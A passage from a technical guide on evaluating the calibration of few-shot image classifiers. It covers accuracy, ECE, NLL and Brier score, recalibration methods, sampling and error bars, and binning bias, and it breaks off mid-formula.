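A real classifier is easy to turn into something like B, as Chidambaram and Ge did with the ImageNet model whose NLL became infinite after histogram binning. The model is a vision transformer, a common type of image network, and was the most downloaded one in a public library of pretrained models. They split ImageNet's 50,000 validation images into 10,000 for recalibration and 40,000 for testing. They measured the model's accuracy on the 10,000 and used that as its confidence on every test image. They divided the remaining probability equally among the other 999 classes and left the predicted classes unchanged.

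For comparison, they recalibrated the same network with temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning, and computed ECE with 15 bins.

| Recalibration | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.14% | 9.42% | 0.65 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.14% | 2.59% | 0.57 | 0.220 |
| Isotonic regression | 83.82% | 4.53% | infinite | 0.241 |
| Histogram binning | 82.03% | 5.06% | infinite | 0.272 |
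| Constant confidence | 85.14% | 0.18% | 1.45 | 0.275 |

The constant's NLL is more than twice the original, yet it looks like the best method by far on accuracy and ECE alone. Its ECE of 0.18% is the difference between the network's accuracy on the 10,000 images and on the 40,000.

That NLL follows almost entirely from the accuracy and the number of classes. The 85% of images the network classifies correctly add about 0.14 to the average. On the other 15%, the true class gets a probability of about 0.00015, which gives a loss of 8.8 per image and adds 1.31 to the average. The original probabilities held information about which images were hard and which other classes were plausible, and the constant removes all of it.

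Chidambaram and Ge got the same result with three other ImageNet networks, and with smaller networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In all six cases the constant gave the lowest ECE, the highest finite NLL and the worst Brier score. Two variants of ECE, one with a different binning scheme and one that smooths instead of binning, don't fix the problem, since both also came out at 0.18% for the vision transformer.

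Chidambaram and Ge list several widely cited papers that report only or mainly accuracy and ECE. They don't dispute those papers' findings, many of which later work has confirmed. They argue that even if nobody would seriously propose giving every prediction the same confidence, it is easy to imagine a less obvious version of this trick that a reader couldn't detect from accuracy and ECE alone. The trick would be just as easy in few-shot work, where average accuracy on earlier tasks could supply the constant confidence.

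NLL and the Brier score both expose the trick if the evaluator computes them from all the class probabilities. Some papers instead score only the confidence in the predicted class, against whether the prediction was right. Chidambaram and Ge show that this can be very misleading. A classifier for 1,000 classes could be wrong on every image, with a confidence barely above 0.001. Its squared error on confidence alone would be about one in a million, which looks nearly perfect, while its full Brier score would be about 1.

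Another check is the AUC for separating correct from wrong predictions, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Any constant confidence gives 0.5, the same as guessing. A and B both score 0.5, and C scores 0.93.

### Why few labels drive the scores apart

Many few-shot methods fit logistic regression to the features from a pretrained network. Each class has one weight per feature, and its logit is the weighted sum of the features. Fitting finds the weights that give the lowest NLL on the support set.

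A 5-way 5-shot task has 25 support images, and the network that Karania and Maul used gives 384 features for each. With more features than images, one can nearly always find weights that produce any logits one likes on the support images, for example 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. The support set is then linearly separable, meaning that a linear classifier can get every image in it right. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, give the short proof for two classes. It works for any labels, so the classifier could fit the 25 images perfectly even if someone had shuffled their labels. (Sixteen images from each of 1,000 classes make 16,000, far more than 384, so there the argument guarantees nothing.)

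Once a classifier labels every support image correctly, doubling all its weights doubles each true class's lead over the others. This pushes the true classes' probabilities closer to 1 and lowers the support NLL. Doubling the weights again lowers it further, so no finite set of weights minimizes it.

The table below shows the effect for a simplified 5-way classifier. On every image, its predicted class leads each of the other four by the same amount. It classifies all of the support images and 80% of the query images correctly.

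| Lead in logits | Confidence | Support NLL | Query accuracy | Query ECE | Query NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| 6 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 1.21 |
| 8 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.60 |

The row with a lead of 6 is classifier A. The classifier's probabilities for the queries are about right at a lead of 3, but the support NLL keeps falling as the lead grows, so nothing in the fitting stops the lead at 3. Accuracy stays the same throughout. ECE levels off at 0.20 because confidence can't go above 1, but the query NLL keeps rising by about 0.2 for each extra unit of lead. At a lead of 80, ECE would still be 0.20 and the query NLL would be 16.

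Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, on separable data, gradient descent without regularisation makes the weights grow indefinitely, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. They proved this growth for several classes as well as for two. The direction of the weights settles towards the boundary that leaves the widest margin around the training examples. Predicted classes depend only on this direction, so accuracy settles too. But if even one test example lies on the wrong side of the final boundary, the test NLL grows without limit.

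The growth is slow, since going from 1,000 steps to 10,000 adds only as much as going from 100 to 1,000, but it still shows up in practice. Soudry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 without regularisation for 4,000 passes through the data. Between pass 50 and pass 4,000, the last layer's weights doubled in size. The network's error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9% over the same period, while its NLL on them rose from 0.52 to 1.18.

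Guo and colleagues reported the same pattern that year for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100. Late in training, its test error fell from 29% to 27% while its test NLL got worse. They also found that strengthening weight decay, a penalty on large weights, kept improving calibration well past the point where accuracy was best. Bauer and colleagues' few-shot results fit this explanation, since changing their regularisation constant affected calibration much more than accuracy.

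Soudry and colleagues argue that the rising NLL doesn't mean the model is getting worse, only that its weights are getting larger, and that training should be stopped based on the error rate. This is reasonable if only the predicted classes matter. Someone who uses the probabilities directly is worse off at an NLL of 1.18 than at 0.52, though recalibration may undo much of the increase.

Wu and colleagues are more concerned about long training. They studied two-class logistic regression with more features than examples and labels noisy enough that even the best classifier makes mistakes. If gradient descent runs forever, the expected NLL goes to infinity and the stated probabilities stay a fixed distance from the true ones. If it stops at the right moment, both problems disappear as the amount of data grows. In their simulation, with 2,000 features and 1,000 examples, the error rate also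 rose once the classifier fitted every training example, so accuracy may settle below its best.

The right time to stop training depends on the true probabilities, which nobody knows, so it is usually chosen with a validation set, which uses up scarce labels. Penalizing large weights has a similar effect to stopping early. Wu and colleagues show that each stopping time corresponds to a penalty strength, with the two sets of weights pointing within 45 degrees of each other. However, one set can be over three times as large as the other, which matters a lot for confidence.

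Berta and colleagues explain the problem with a simplified model of two bell-shaped classes. In this model, a linear classifier has an "expertise level", which measures how well the direction of its weights matches the best possible direction, and a "confidence level", which is the size of its weights. The error rate and the refinement part of the NLL depend only on expertise. The classifier is calibrated when the two levels are equal, but fitting does not ensure that they are. A small support set tends to lower expertise, while separability raises confidence.

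### When confidence can't go high enough

Some few-shot classifiers have the opposite problem because of how they compute their logits. A cosine classifier compares the image's features with a list of numbers for each class, using the cosine of the angle between them. This similarity runs from −1 to 1. The logit is the similarity multiplied by a scale, $s$, so with $N$ classes the highest possible confidence is

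$$
\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+(N-1)e^{-s}} = \frac{1}{1+(N-1)e^{-2s}}
$$

A classifier that applies a softmax to cosine similarities with a scale of 1 can give a confidence of at most 0.65 when there are five classes. It reaches that maximum only when an image has a similarity of 1 to one class and −1 to the other four. An image with a similarity of 0.8 to one class and 0.3 to each of the others gets a confidence of only 0.29. The maximum falls as classes are added, to 0.28 for 20 classes and 0.007 for 1,000.

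Suppose such a cosine classifier gets 95% of its queries right, with a lead of 1 on every image. Its confidence is 0.40, so its ECE is 0.55, and its NLL is 0.95. Classifier C has a better NLL, 0.69, even though its accuracy is 25 percentage points lower. Perfect recalibration would reduce the cosine classifier's NLL to about 0.27. An accurate classifier can therefore have a poor NLL because its confidence is too low or too high, and these problems need opposite corrections.

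The two faults also affect ECE and NLL differently. In the table of leads, the classifier with a lead of 1 has twice the ECE of the one with a lead of 6 but a lower NLL, although both predict the same classes. This is because underconfidence can raise NLL only by a limited amount. With a scale of 1 and five classes, no single image can add more than about 3.4 to the total.

A larger scale raises the ceiling on confidence. In a 5-way task, a scale of 3 raises it to 0.99. Too large a scale makes the classifier overconfident, just as large weights do, so someone still has to choose the value using labelled data.

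### Recalibrating different images differently

Temperature scaling applies one correction to all images. More flexible methods can apply different corrections to different kinds of images, which may also improve how well the probabilities separate easy images from hard ones. That improvement lowers NLL but doesn't necessarily lower ECE.

Lavi, Shapira and Rappoport (2025), in *Clustered Calibration*, tested a method that groups examples by their features inside the model and fits a separate calibration correction for each group, keeping each one close to a shared correction. Each new example gets a blend of these corrections, weighted by how near the example is to each group.

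Lavi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a yes-or-no question and two equally common groups. The answer is "yes" for 70% of one group and 30% of the other. A classifier that always gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 has an ECE of 0 and an NLL of 0.693. A recalibrated classifier gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 for the first group and 0.4 for the second. These probabilities are closer to the true rates, so the NLL falls to 0.632, but the ECE rises to 0.1. The researchers prove that an example like this exists for any fixed choice of two or more bins.

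The classifier that always has a confidence of 0.5 is calibrated, and the other is underconfident by 0.1, so their description of ECE as misranking the two seems too strong. The underconfident classifier is still more useful, for the same reason that C is more useful than B.

Their experiments give some idea of how often this matters. They compared the best clustered method with the best ordinary one on six tabular datasets (mostly medical) at six model sizes, making 36 comparisons. The clustered method had the better NLL in all 36 and the better Brier score in 34. Its ECE was sometimes better and sometimes worse, and 4.6% worse on average. The gains were small, though, with NLL improving by only 0.5% on average. Their "ECE" also squares the gaps and uses equally filled bins, so its values aren't comparable with ordinary ECE.

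Their image results are closer to few-shot work. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling had a better ECE than a clustered method (0.039 against 0.048) but a worse NLL (1.642 against 1.616) and a worse Brier score. On a set of blood-cell images, using a separate temperature for each range of confidence cut ECE from 0.027 to 0.014 but raised NLL from 0.319 to 0.331, while accuracy stayed at 89.4%.

NLL and the Brier score sometimes disagreed too. On ImageNet, that same method had a better NLL than vector scaling, which adjusts each class's logit separately, but a worse Brier score and ECE. Across all the methods tested on tabular data, the ranking by Brier score correlated more closely with the ranking by ECE (0.94) than with the ranking by NLL (0.88). These disagreements seem to matter mostly when choosing between methods with similar scores.

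### Finding the cause of a disagreement

A good first step is to apply temperature scaling to both classifiers and compare their NLLs again. Each temperature should be fitted on data other than the test images. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) examines models before and after temperature scaling because differences in overall confidence can hide other trends. If the ranking reverses after scaling, the original difference came mainly from how confident the classifiers were. If it doesn't, one classifier probably separates the classes better, or has a fault like C's that a single temperature can't fix.

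Berta and colleagues use the same quantity to decide when to stop training. For image networks, this gave a lower test NLL than stopping when ordinary validation NLL was lowest. The benefit was less clear on small tabular datasets, which is a reason for caution when only a few labels are available.

The table below lists the common patterns. Each row compares a new classifier with an old one on the same images, assuming the differences are too large to be due to chance.

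| Pattern | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy up, NLL up | Too much confidence in the remaining mistakes, or too little confidence everywhere | Average confidence minus accuracy, then NLL after temperature scaling |
| Accuracy steady, query NLL up, support NLL near zero | Weights growing on a separable support set | Fewer fitting steps or a stronger penalty on the weights, chosen on other tasks |
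| ECE down, NLL up | Confidences bunched around the average accuracy, or tiny probabilities for some true classes | Histogram of confidences, AUC for right against wrong, images with the highest NLL |
| ECE up, NLL down | Better separation of easy and hard images, or a change from overconfidence to underconfidence | Average confidence minus accuracy, then NLL after recalibration |
| Accuracy down, NLL down | Less overconfidence, or better separation of easy and hard images | NLL after temperature scaling, and whether anyone will use the probabilities |
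| Accuracy and ECE steady, NLL down | Better separation of easy and hard images, or a better split of the remaining probability | AUC for right against wrong, and the true class's probability on wrong predictions |
| Brier score down, NLL up | Tiny probabilities for a few true classes | Images with the highest NLL, and any floor used for clipping |

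## Choosing labelled images, test images and error bars

The patterns in that table only mean something if the differences are larger than chance would produce. How large chance differences are depends on how the evaluator picks the labelled images and the test images. A few-shot evaluation can follow these steps:

1. Fix the classes, or the rule for drawing them, and the number of labelled images per class.
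2. Set the test images aside. Keep related images, such as several scans of one patient, on the same side of the split.
3. Draw several support sets at random from the remaining images, and give every method the same ones.
4. Choose each method's settings without using the test images.
5. Fit the classifier to each support set.
6. Run each fitted classifier on its test images. For every image, save the logits of all the classes, the true class, and a label for the image and the support set.
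7. Compute accuracy, ECE and NLL from that one file.

In a test made of small tasks, the queries are the test images, and step 2 applies within each task. The same photograph may be a support image in one task and a query in another.

Saving the logits for every test image takes little disk space. For 600 5-way tasks with 75 queries each, the 225,000 logits take up less than a megabyte. One run over ImageNet's 50,000 validation images takes about 200 megabytes. Logits are safer to save than probabilities, which can round to zero. Computing all three scores from one file also ensures that they describe the same classifier. If a paper took its accuracy from the training step with the best accuracy and its ECE from a different step with the best ECE, no single classifier would have both scores.

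### Many small tasks or one full test set

If an evaluator draws 600 five-way tasks with 15 queries per class, there are 600 support sets and 45,000 predictions. The final score averages over the choice of classes, labelled images and queries, so it estimates performance on a new random five-class problem from the same dataset. This is useful for comparing general-purpose methods, but less useful to a hospital that wants to recognise the same eight skin conditions every day.

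Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2024), in *Transfer Learning with Informative Priors*, used the other common design to compare three ways of fine-tuning a pretrained network on five datasets. They drew three separate training sets of each size, tuned and fitted every method on each set, and scored it on the dataset's complete test set. They reported the mean, lowest and highest of the three results. Each mean covers three choices of labelled images, with the classes held fixed.

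A large test set does nothing about the luck of the labelled images. With $R$ support sets and $n$ shared test images, the standard error of the average accuracy is roughly

$$
\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_S^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_I^2}{n}}
$$

where $\sigma_S$ is the standard deviation of accuracy between support sets and $\sigma_I$ is the standard deviation between images of being right or wrong. Take the 7 percentage points that Kang and colleagues found for CoOp with one image per class as $\sigma_S$. At 80% accuracy, $\sigma_I$ is 40 points. Three support sets and 10,000 test images then give a standard error of about 4.1 points. Using ten times as many test images would only reduce it to 4.0, but ten times as many support sets would reduce it to 1.3.

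The range from three draws is also easy to misread, because a fourth draw would fall outside it half the time. The fourth is equally likely to rank first, second, third or last among the four. The range can still be wide. In Harvey and colleagues' study, the accuracy of standard fine-tuning ran from 12.6% to 40.6% with one image per class on a dataset of 102 flower species. A 95% confidence interval for the mean, using Student's t-distribution to allow for the small number of draws, extends 2.5 standard deviations either way with three draws, 0.7 with ten and 0.5 with twenty, so ten draws are a sensible minimum when fitting takes little compute.

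Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*, call this problem the "sampling lottery". They fine-tuned a pretrained network on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten classes. With one labelled image per class, the 95% range of single-task accuracy ran from below 50% to above 80%. They argue that many published rankings, which rest on one to three draws, could change completely with a different random seed. Their benchmark, FewTrans, uses 600 tasks from each of ten datasets. For most datasets, it varies the number of classes between 2 and 15 and gives some classes more labelled images than others, up to a maximum of ten.

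An average over hundreds of tasks hides the ones on which a classifier does badly. *Worst Case Matters for Few-Shot Recognition* (2022) describes a test in which accuracy was close to 100% on the best task and 37.33% on the worst, and argues for reporting the worst case. Reporting it makes sense for a user who will only have one support set. However, the worst result tends to get worse as an evaluator runs more tasks, so a low percentile, such as the 5th, is easier to compare between papers.

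### Tuning without extra labels

Fitting methods have settings, such as the learning rate (the size of each change to the weights) and the number of passes through the support set. If an evaluator chooses these settings on the test images, the score will be too good, because the settings were chosen partly for how they happened to suit those images. *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the original version of Tip-Adapter, a popular method for adapting CLIP, searches for two of its settings on the test set.

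A separate validation set avoids that problem, but it misrepresents the few-shot setting if it is larger than the support set. The flower dataset comes with 1,020 validation images, so an evaluator who fits a classifier to 102 images, one per species, and tunes it on the validation set has used 1,122 labelled images. Anyone who had that many would train on most of them. Harvey and colleagues ignored the supplied validation set for this reason.

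The extra labels in a validation set can raise accuracy considerably. Li and colleagues measured this effect for GDA, a method that models each class's image features as a Gaussian distribution and mixes the result with CLIP's text-based scores. With two labelled images per class, average accuracy was 70.2% when they chose the mixing weight on a validation set, 64.6% when they chose it using only the support set, and 57.8% with a fixed default weight. With sixteen images per class, choosing the weight on the validation set gave an accuracy only 0.5 percentage points higher than using the support set alone.

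They chose the weight from the support set using leave-one-out cross-validation. They hid one labelled image, predicted its class from the others, repeated this for every image and kept the weight that classified the most images correctly. For a simpler method, which mixes each class's average image features with its text features, the weight chosen this way scored within 0.8 points of the best possible weight.

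Luo and colleagues are more pessimistic about cross-validation. They fine-tuned whole networks, which meant choosing two learning rates and the number of passes. With few labelled images, five-fold cross-validation gave lower accuracy than the settings that worked best on average for that dataset. The best settings also varied with the support set. Across ten EuroSAT tasks with one image per class, the best number of passes ranged from 15 to 40, and the best learning rate for the pretrained layers varied by a factor of 25. The two papers probably differ because a few labels are enough to choose one setting but not three that affect each other.

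Several rules keep the label count honest:

- Split the support set. Harvey and colleagues held out a fifth of the labelled images, chose the settings with the lowest NLL on them, and refitted the classifier to all the labelled images. With one image per class this works badly, because holding out an image removes its class from training.
- Fix the settings in advance. *A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) does this for several published methods. For one of them, it uses a mixing value of 0.2 on every dataset because that value had worked best on ImageNet.
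- Combine many settings. Luo and colleagues fit the classifier with each combination in a grid and average the logits. On EuroSAT with one image per class, nine combinations of learning rates gave accuracies from 42.5% to 71.0%, and their ensemble gave 70.2%.
- Tune on outside images. *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition* (2025) retrieves images from open data and uses them as a validation set.

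The ensemble of settings looks attractive, but Luo and colleagues evaluated it only by accuracy. Averaging logits also changes confidence, so anyone who uses the ensemble should check NLL and ECE as well.

Some settings affect NLL much more than accuracy, so tuning for accuracy can leave NLL far from its best. If the probabilities matter, it is better to tune for NLL. A report should state the measure used for tuning and count every labelled image from the new classes, including any used for recalibration.

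These choices can determine whether fitting helps. *Few-Shot, Now for Real* (2025) tested medical image models without a validation set and with unbalanced support sets, since some diseases are rarer than others. Existing methods lost accuracy under these conditions, and sometimes did worse than the pretrained model without fitting.

### Intervals when tasks reuse images

Papers that use many small tasks usually report a 95% confidence interval for average accuracy. If $T$ tasks have accuracies with standard deviation $s$, the interval is the average plus or minus $1.96\,s/\sqrt{T}$. This formula assumes the tasks are independent, but evaluators normally draw each one from the full dataset, so the same images appear in many tasks.

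Lafargue and colleagues compared this practice with sampling that never uses an image twice. The table gives some of their results for logistic regression on CLIP features, in 5-way 5-shot tasks with 15 queries per class.

| Dataset | Test images | Accuracy with reuse, 600 tasks (%) | Accuracy without reuse (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTD (textures) | 840 | 79.59 ± 0.52 | 84.00 ± 4.50 |
| Aircraft | 1,500 | 75.79 ± 0.85 | 69.90 ± 5.59 |
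| Traffic Signs | 39,252 | 82.99 ± 0.87 | 77.02 ± 0.92 |
| Quickdraw (drawings) | 7,710,295 | 75.79 ± 0.66 | 75.54 ± 0.36 |

Each task uses 100 images, so 600 tasks use each of the 840 DTD images about 71 times on average. Without reuse, there are enough images for at most eight tasks. The standard deviation of accuracy across tasks, estimated from the intervals, is similar in both cases, at about 6.5 percentage points with reuse and about 5 without. The interval without reuse is nearly nine times as wide mainly because it is based on so few tasks.

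The interval of ±0.52 shows where the average would probably fall if someone drew another 600 tasks from the same 840 photographs, not how the classifier would do on other photographs of textures. Running 2,000 tasks would shrink the interval to about ±0.28 without adding any new photographs. Quickdraw, by contrast, has so many images that 600 tasks use only a small fraction of them. Sampling without reuse allows far more tasks there, so the interval is narrower.

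DTD has 120 images per class, so its 840 test images show only seven textures, and any two 5-way tasks share at least three of them. Lafargue and colleagues treat the classes as random draws too, but with so much overlap, even the wider interval of ±4.50 can describe only new photographs of those seven textures, and a claim about new textures would need more classes.

The two procedures can also give different averages, by 6 points on Traffic Signs, for example. When sampling without reuse, Lafargue and colleagues keep drawing tasks until fewer than five classes have enough images left. Classes with many images therefore appear in more tasks, and the last tasks contain only those classes. This may explain much of the 6-point drop, because some signs have far more images than others. An evaluator can avoid the problem by using the same number of images from every class.

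The number of queries per task also affects the width of the interval. Fewer queries make each task's accuracy noisier but leave enough images for more tasks. Without reusing images, Lafargue and colleagues got the narrowest intervals with fewer than the usual 15 queries per class: one for 1-shot tasks, about five for 5-shot tasks and about seven for 10-shot tasks.

### Comparing classifiers on the same tasks

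Five similar road signs are hard for any classifier to tell apart. If two classifiers face the same tasks, an evaluator can subtract one accuracy from the other in each task, so that much of the variation in difficulty cancels out. The interval for the average difference then uses the standard deviation of these differences. If both classifiers' accuracies have variance $\sigma^2$ across tasks and correlation $\rho$, the variance of the difference is

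$$
\operatorname{Var}(a_t - b_t) = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho)
$$

where $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the two accuracies on task $t$. Lafargue and colleagues found a correlation of 0.675 between two classifiers on Traffic Signs. At that value, a paired interval is about 43% narrower than one for two classifiers tested on separate tasks, and reaches the same precision with a third as many tasks.

The evaluation included 135 comparisons between pairs of classifiers across nine datasets, all without reusing images. Checking whether the two classifiers' separate intervals overlapped identified a clear winner in 57 comparisons, and paired tests did so in 94.

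On Traffic Signs, the ranking of two classifiers reversed when tasks no longer reused images. One classifier used CLIP features and predicted the class with the nearest average feature vector. The other was a fine-tuned version of DINO, a network pretrained on unlabelled images. The CLIP classifier was significantly worse on tasks that reused images. Without reuse, the two classifiers' intervals overlapped, but the CLIP classifier was significantly better in a paired test.

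The change of tasks must have caused the reversal, because pairing alone doesn't change the average difference on a given set of tasks. Lafargue and colleagues conclude that a dataset can happen to favour a method that is worse on the wider population of images. The different mix of signs is another possible explanation, and their results don't distinguish between the two. Under either explanation, the first interval looked conclusive but didn't support a general claim about road signs.

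With enough tasks, a paired test can also detect differences too small to matter. Luo and colleagues gave every method the same sequence of tasks and compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, which learns small low-rank corrections to the weights. LoRA was 0.85 percentage points more accurate, with a p-value of about one in a million. But that gap was only about a fifth of the standard deviation of the differences between tasks, and the authors call it negligible in practice. (Their p-values and effect sizes fit about 50 tasks per dataset, not the 600 they state.)

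Pairing also works with a full test set if every method uses the same support sets. Each support set then gives one difference between two methods' scores, so three support sets give only three differences, however large the test set is.

### Paired differences in NLL

NLL is an average over images, so the same method applies. For each task, the evaluator subtracts one classifier's average NLL from the other's, then computes an interval for the mean of these differences. But a few confident mistakes can dominate the result.

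Suppose two classifiers, P and Q, are tested on eight tasks with 75 queries each, and Q's NLL is 0.03 lower on every task. Changing the predictions on a single query, so that P gives the true class a probability of 0.2 and Q gives it one in a million, raises Q's NLL on that task by 0.16 relative to P's. Q's average advantage then shrinks from 0.03 to 0.01, with a 95% interval of ±0.05, so one image out of 600 is enough to make a consistent advantage inconclusive.

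Removing that image would be a mistake, because Q made the error and might make it again. It is better to report the interval along with the median difference, the number of tasks each classifier won and the images with the highest losses. If Q wins seven tasks out of eight but has one very large loss, the choice of classifier depends on how much harm such an error would do.

The opposite problem is harder to notice. If Q makes this kind of mistake on one image in 2,000, about 74% of tests with 600 images will contain no example of it. The interval will then be narrow and Q will look better than it is. No calculation on those 600 images can show that these mistakes are missing. The Brier score is less sensitive to such mistakes, so its intervals tend to be more stable.

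### Resampling for ECE

ECE exists only for a group of predictions, so there is no list of per-image values whose standard deviation gives an interval.

The usual way to put error bars on an ECE pooled over many tasks is the bootstrap, which imitates new data by resampling the data at hand. One draws as many tasks as there were originally, with replacement, and keeps all the queries from each drawn task. One then computes ECE from the resampled predictions and repeats the process a thousand times or more. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results form a 95% interval. To compare two classifiers, one uses the same resampled tasks for both and records the difference in ECE each time. The same resamples can also provide intervals for accuracy and NLL.

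Error bars should come from resampling whole tasks instead of single queries. All the queries in a task share a support set and a set of classes, so a poor support set can spoil many predictions at once. In Lafargue and colleagues' test on Traffic Signs, which reused images across tasks, the interval for average accuracy was ±0.87 percentage points. Treating the 45,000 queries as independent would have given about ±0.35. The same applies to ECE, since a poor support set may make a classifier overconfident on many queries together. Resampling whole tasks doesn't correct for reused images, so the original tasks should not share images if the interval is meant to cover new ones.

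With a full test set, the evaluator can resample the support sets, keeping each with its fitted classifier, and then resample the test images, using the same resampled images for every classifier. This needs a fair number of support sets. With only three, there are just ten different resamples, ignoring order, so it is better to report the three ECEs individually.

Ferrer and Ramos describe a simpler version that resamples only the test images. It treats the fitted classifier as fixed, so the interval is right for someone deploying that exact classifier but too narrow for someone judging the method. They warn that if the evaluator fits a recalibration step on the test data by cross-validation, that step must be refitted in every resample. Copies of the same image must also stay in the same fold, or the recalibration step will be tested on images it was trained on.

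Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024), in *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error*, found that bootstrap intervals for calibration error contain the true value less often than they should, especially when the true error is small. They explain why with a simpler problem, estimating the square of an unknown mean. The error of that estimate shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of observations $n$ grows, unless the mean is zero, in which case it shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ and the estimate can only be too high. Calibration error behaves similarly, so a method that works for a badly calibrated classifier can fail for a well-calibrated one.

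Sun and colleagues offer an alternative for the version of ECE that squares the gaps. They correct the estimate for its upward bias on small samples, then compute an interval that allows for both kinds of behaviour and includes zero if the estimate is small enough. Their method assumes independent images and one fixed classifier, so it suits a full test set but not queries pooled from many tasks. They suggest that if the interval includes zero, a developer can argue that the classifier is indistinguishable from a calibrated one. That argument is weak when there are few test images, because the interval may also include large errors.

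### Claims about more than one dataset

Many papers average over about ten datasets and conclude that one method is better in general. The sample size for such a claim is the number of datasets. Li and colleagues ran 4,800 combinations of dataset, pretrained model, number of labelled images, support set and text prompt, but they had only ten datasets, so they bootstrapped whole datasets. Resampling individual combinations would have made their intervals roughly ten times narrower, because results from the same dataset share test images and classes.

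Ten is a small sample for a bootstrap, and in Li and colleagues' simulation, nominal 95% percentile intervals contained the true value only 89.3% of the time. Using Student's t-distribution with the bootstrap standard error raised this to between 93.7% and 94.8%. They applied this approach to differences in accuracy, but it also works for differences in NLL or ECE if every dataset has scores for both methods.

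## Computing calibration error: bins, sample size and bias

ECE estimates are biased, meaning that on average they differ from the true calibration error. Error bars don't show this bias, only how much a score would vary from one sample to the next, and resampling doesn't remove it. The bias depends on the number of test images and how the evaluator groups them into bins. With a few hundred images, it can be larger than the true calibration error.

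### The algorithm on ten predictions

ECE averages the gaps between accuracy and confidence over the bins, weighted by bin size. The weighting cancels the division by bin size inside each gap, so the formula can also be written as

$$
\text{ECE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big|\sum_{i \in \text{bin } m}(r_i-\hat{p}_i)\Big|
$$

where $r_i$ is 1 if the prediction for image $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. Here are ten predictions in order of confidence:

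| Confidence | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right? | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

With five equal-width bins, each covering 0.2, the lowest bin is empty. The inner sums for the other four are −0.35, 0, −0.40 and −0.68, so ECE is 1.43/10, or 0.143. With five equal-mass bins of two predictions each, the sums are 0.20, −0.20, −0.60, 0.13 and −0.96, and ECE is 0.209. A single bin holding all ten predictions also gives 0.143, and ten bins with one prediction each give 0.385.

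In a 5-way task, confidence can't fall below 0.2, so the lowest three of 15 equal-width bins from 0 to 1 stay empty. With equal-mass bins, predictions with identical confidence should go in the same bin. Classifier B, which had a confidence of 0.70 on all 1,000 images and an ECE of zero, would get an ECE of about 0.04 if the software split its predictions randomly into 15 equal-mass bins.

### Reliability diagrams

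A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. If a classifier is perfectly calibrated, its points lie on the diagonal, apart from random variation. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. ECE is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of images in each bin.

The diagram for classifier C has two points. Its 600 easy images have a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 1.00, so their point is slightly above the diagonal. Its 400 hard images have a confidence of 0.40 and an accuracy of 0.25, so their point is well below it. A developer can see from the diagram that C is underconfident on easy images and overconfident on hard ones, which its ECE of 0.09 doesn't show.

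The points can also be far from the diagonal by chance. If 200 images are split evenly into five bins, each has 40. At a true accuracy of 0.7, the accuracy measured on 40 images has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, so a point 14 points off the diagonal isn't unusual. Printing the number of images in each bin helps, as does drawing the range in which a calibrated classifier's points would usually fall. This matters most with equal-width bins, where a bar for three images looks as reliable as a bar for 900.

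### Why wide bins understate the error

Classifier C's average confidence is 0.73 and its accuracy is 0.70. If all its predictions went into one bin, its ECE would be 0.03 instead of 0.09, because its underconfidence on easy images would cancel part of its overconfidence on hard ones.

In general, splitting a bin in two can raise ECE or leave it the same, but never lower it, because the absolute value of a sum is never more than the sum of the absolute values. Futami and Fujisawa (2024) explain in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* that, with unlimited images, binned ECE can fall below the true calibration error but can't exceed it.

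Going from 10 to 15 bins can raise or lower ECE, because the 15 bins are not a subdivision of the 10. *Calibration in One Go* (Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera, 2026) reports ECE with several bin counts for networks trained on CIFAR-10. A network trained with label smoothing, which softens the target labels, had an ECE of 6.37% with 10 bins, 5.32% with 15 and 6.72% with 100. A network that learned a temperature during training had 5.52% with both 10 and 15 bins. The learned-temperature network therefore has the lower ECE with 10 bins and the label-smoothing network has the lower ECE with 15, which are two of the most common bin counts, although the difference at 15 bins is smaller than the variation between training runs.

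### Why small bins overstate the error

When a bin contains few images, its accuracy differs from its average confidence by chance, even if the classifier is perfectly calibrated. ECE uses the absolute values of these differences, so positive and negative ones add to the total instead of cancelling out.

The size of this effect is easy to estimate for a perfectly calibrated classifier. Suppose $M$ equal-mass bins each hold $n/M$ images. In a bin where the confidences are close to $p$, the measured accuracy has a mean of $p$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)M/n}$. The gap between accuracy and confidence is roughly bell-shaped around zero, and the absolute value of such a quantity averages $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. Averaging over the bins gives

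$$
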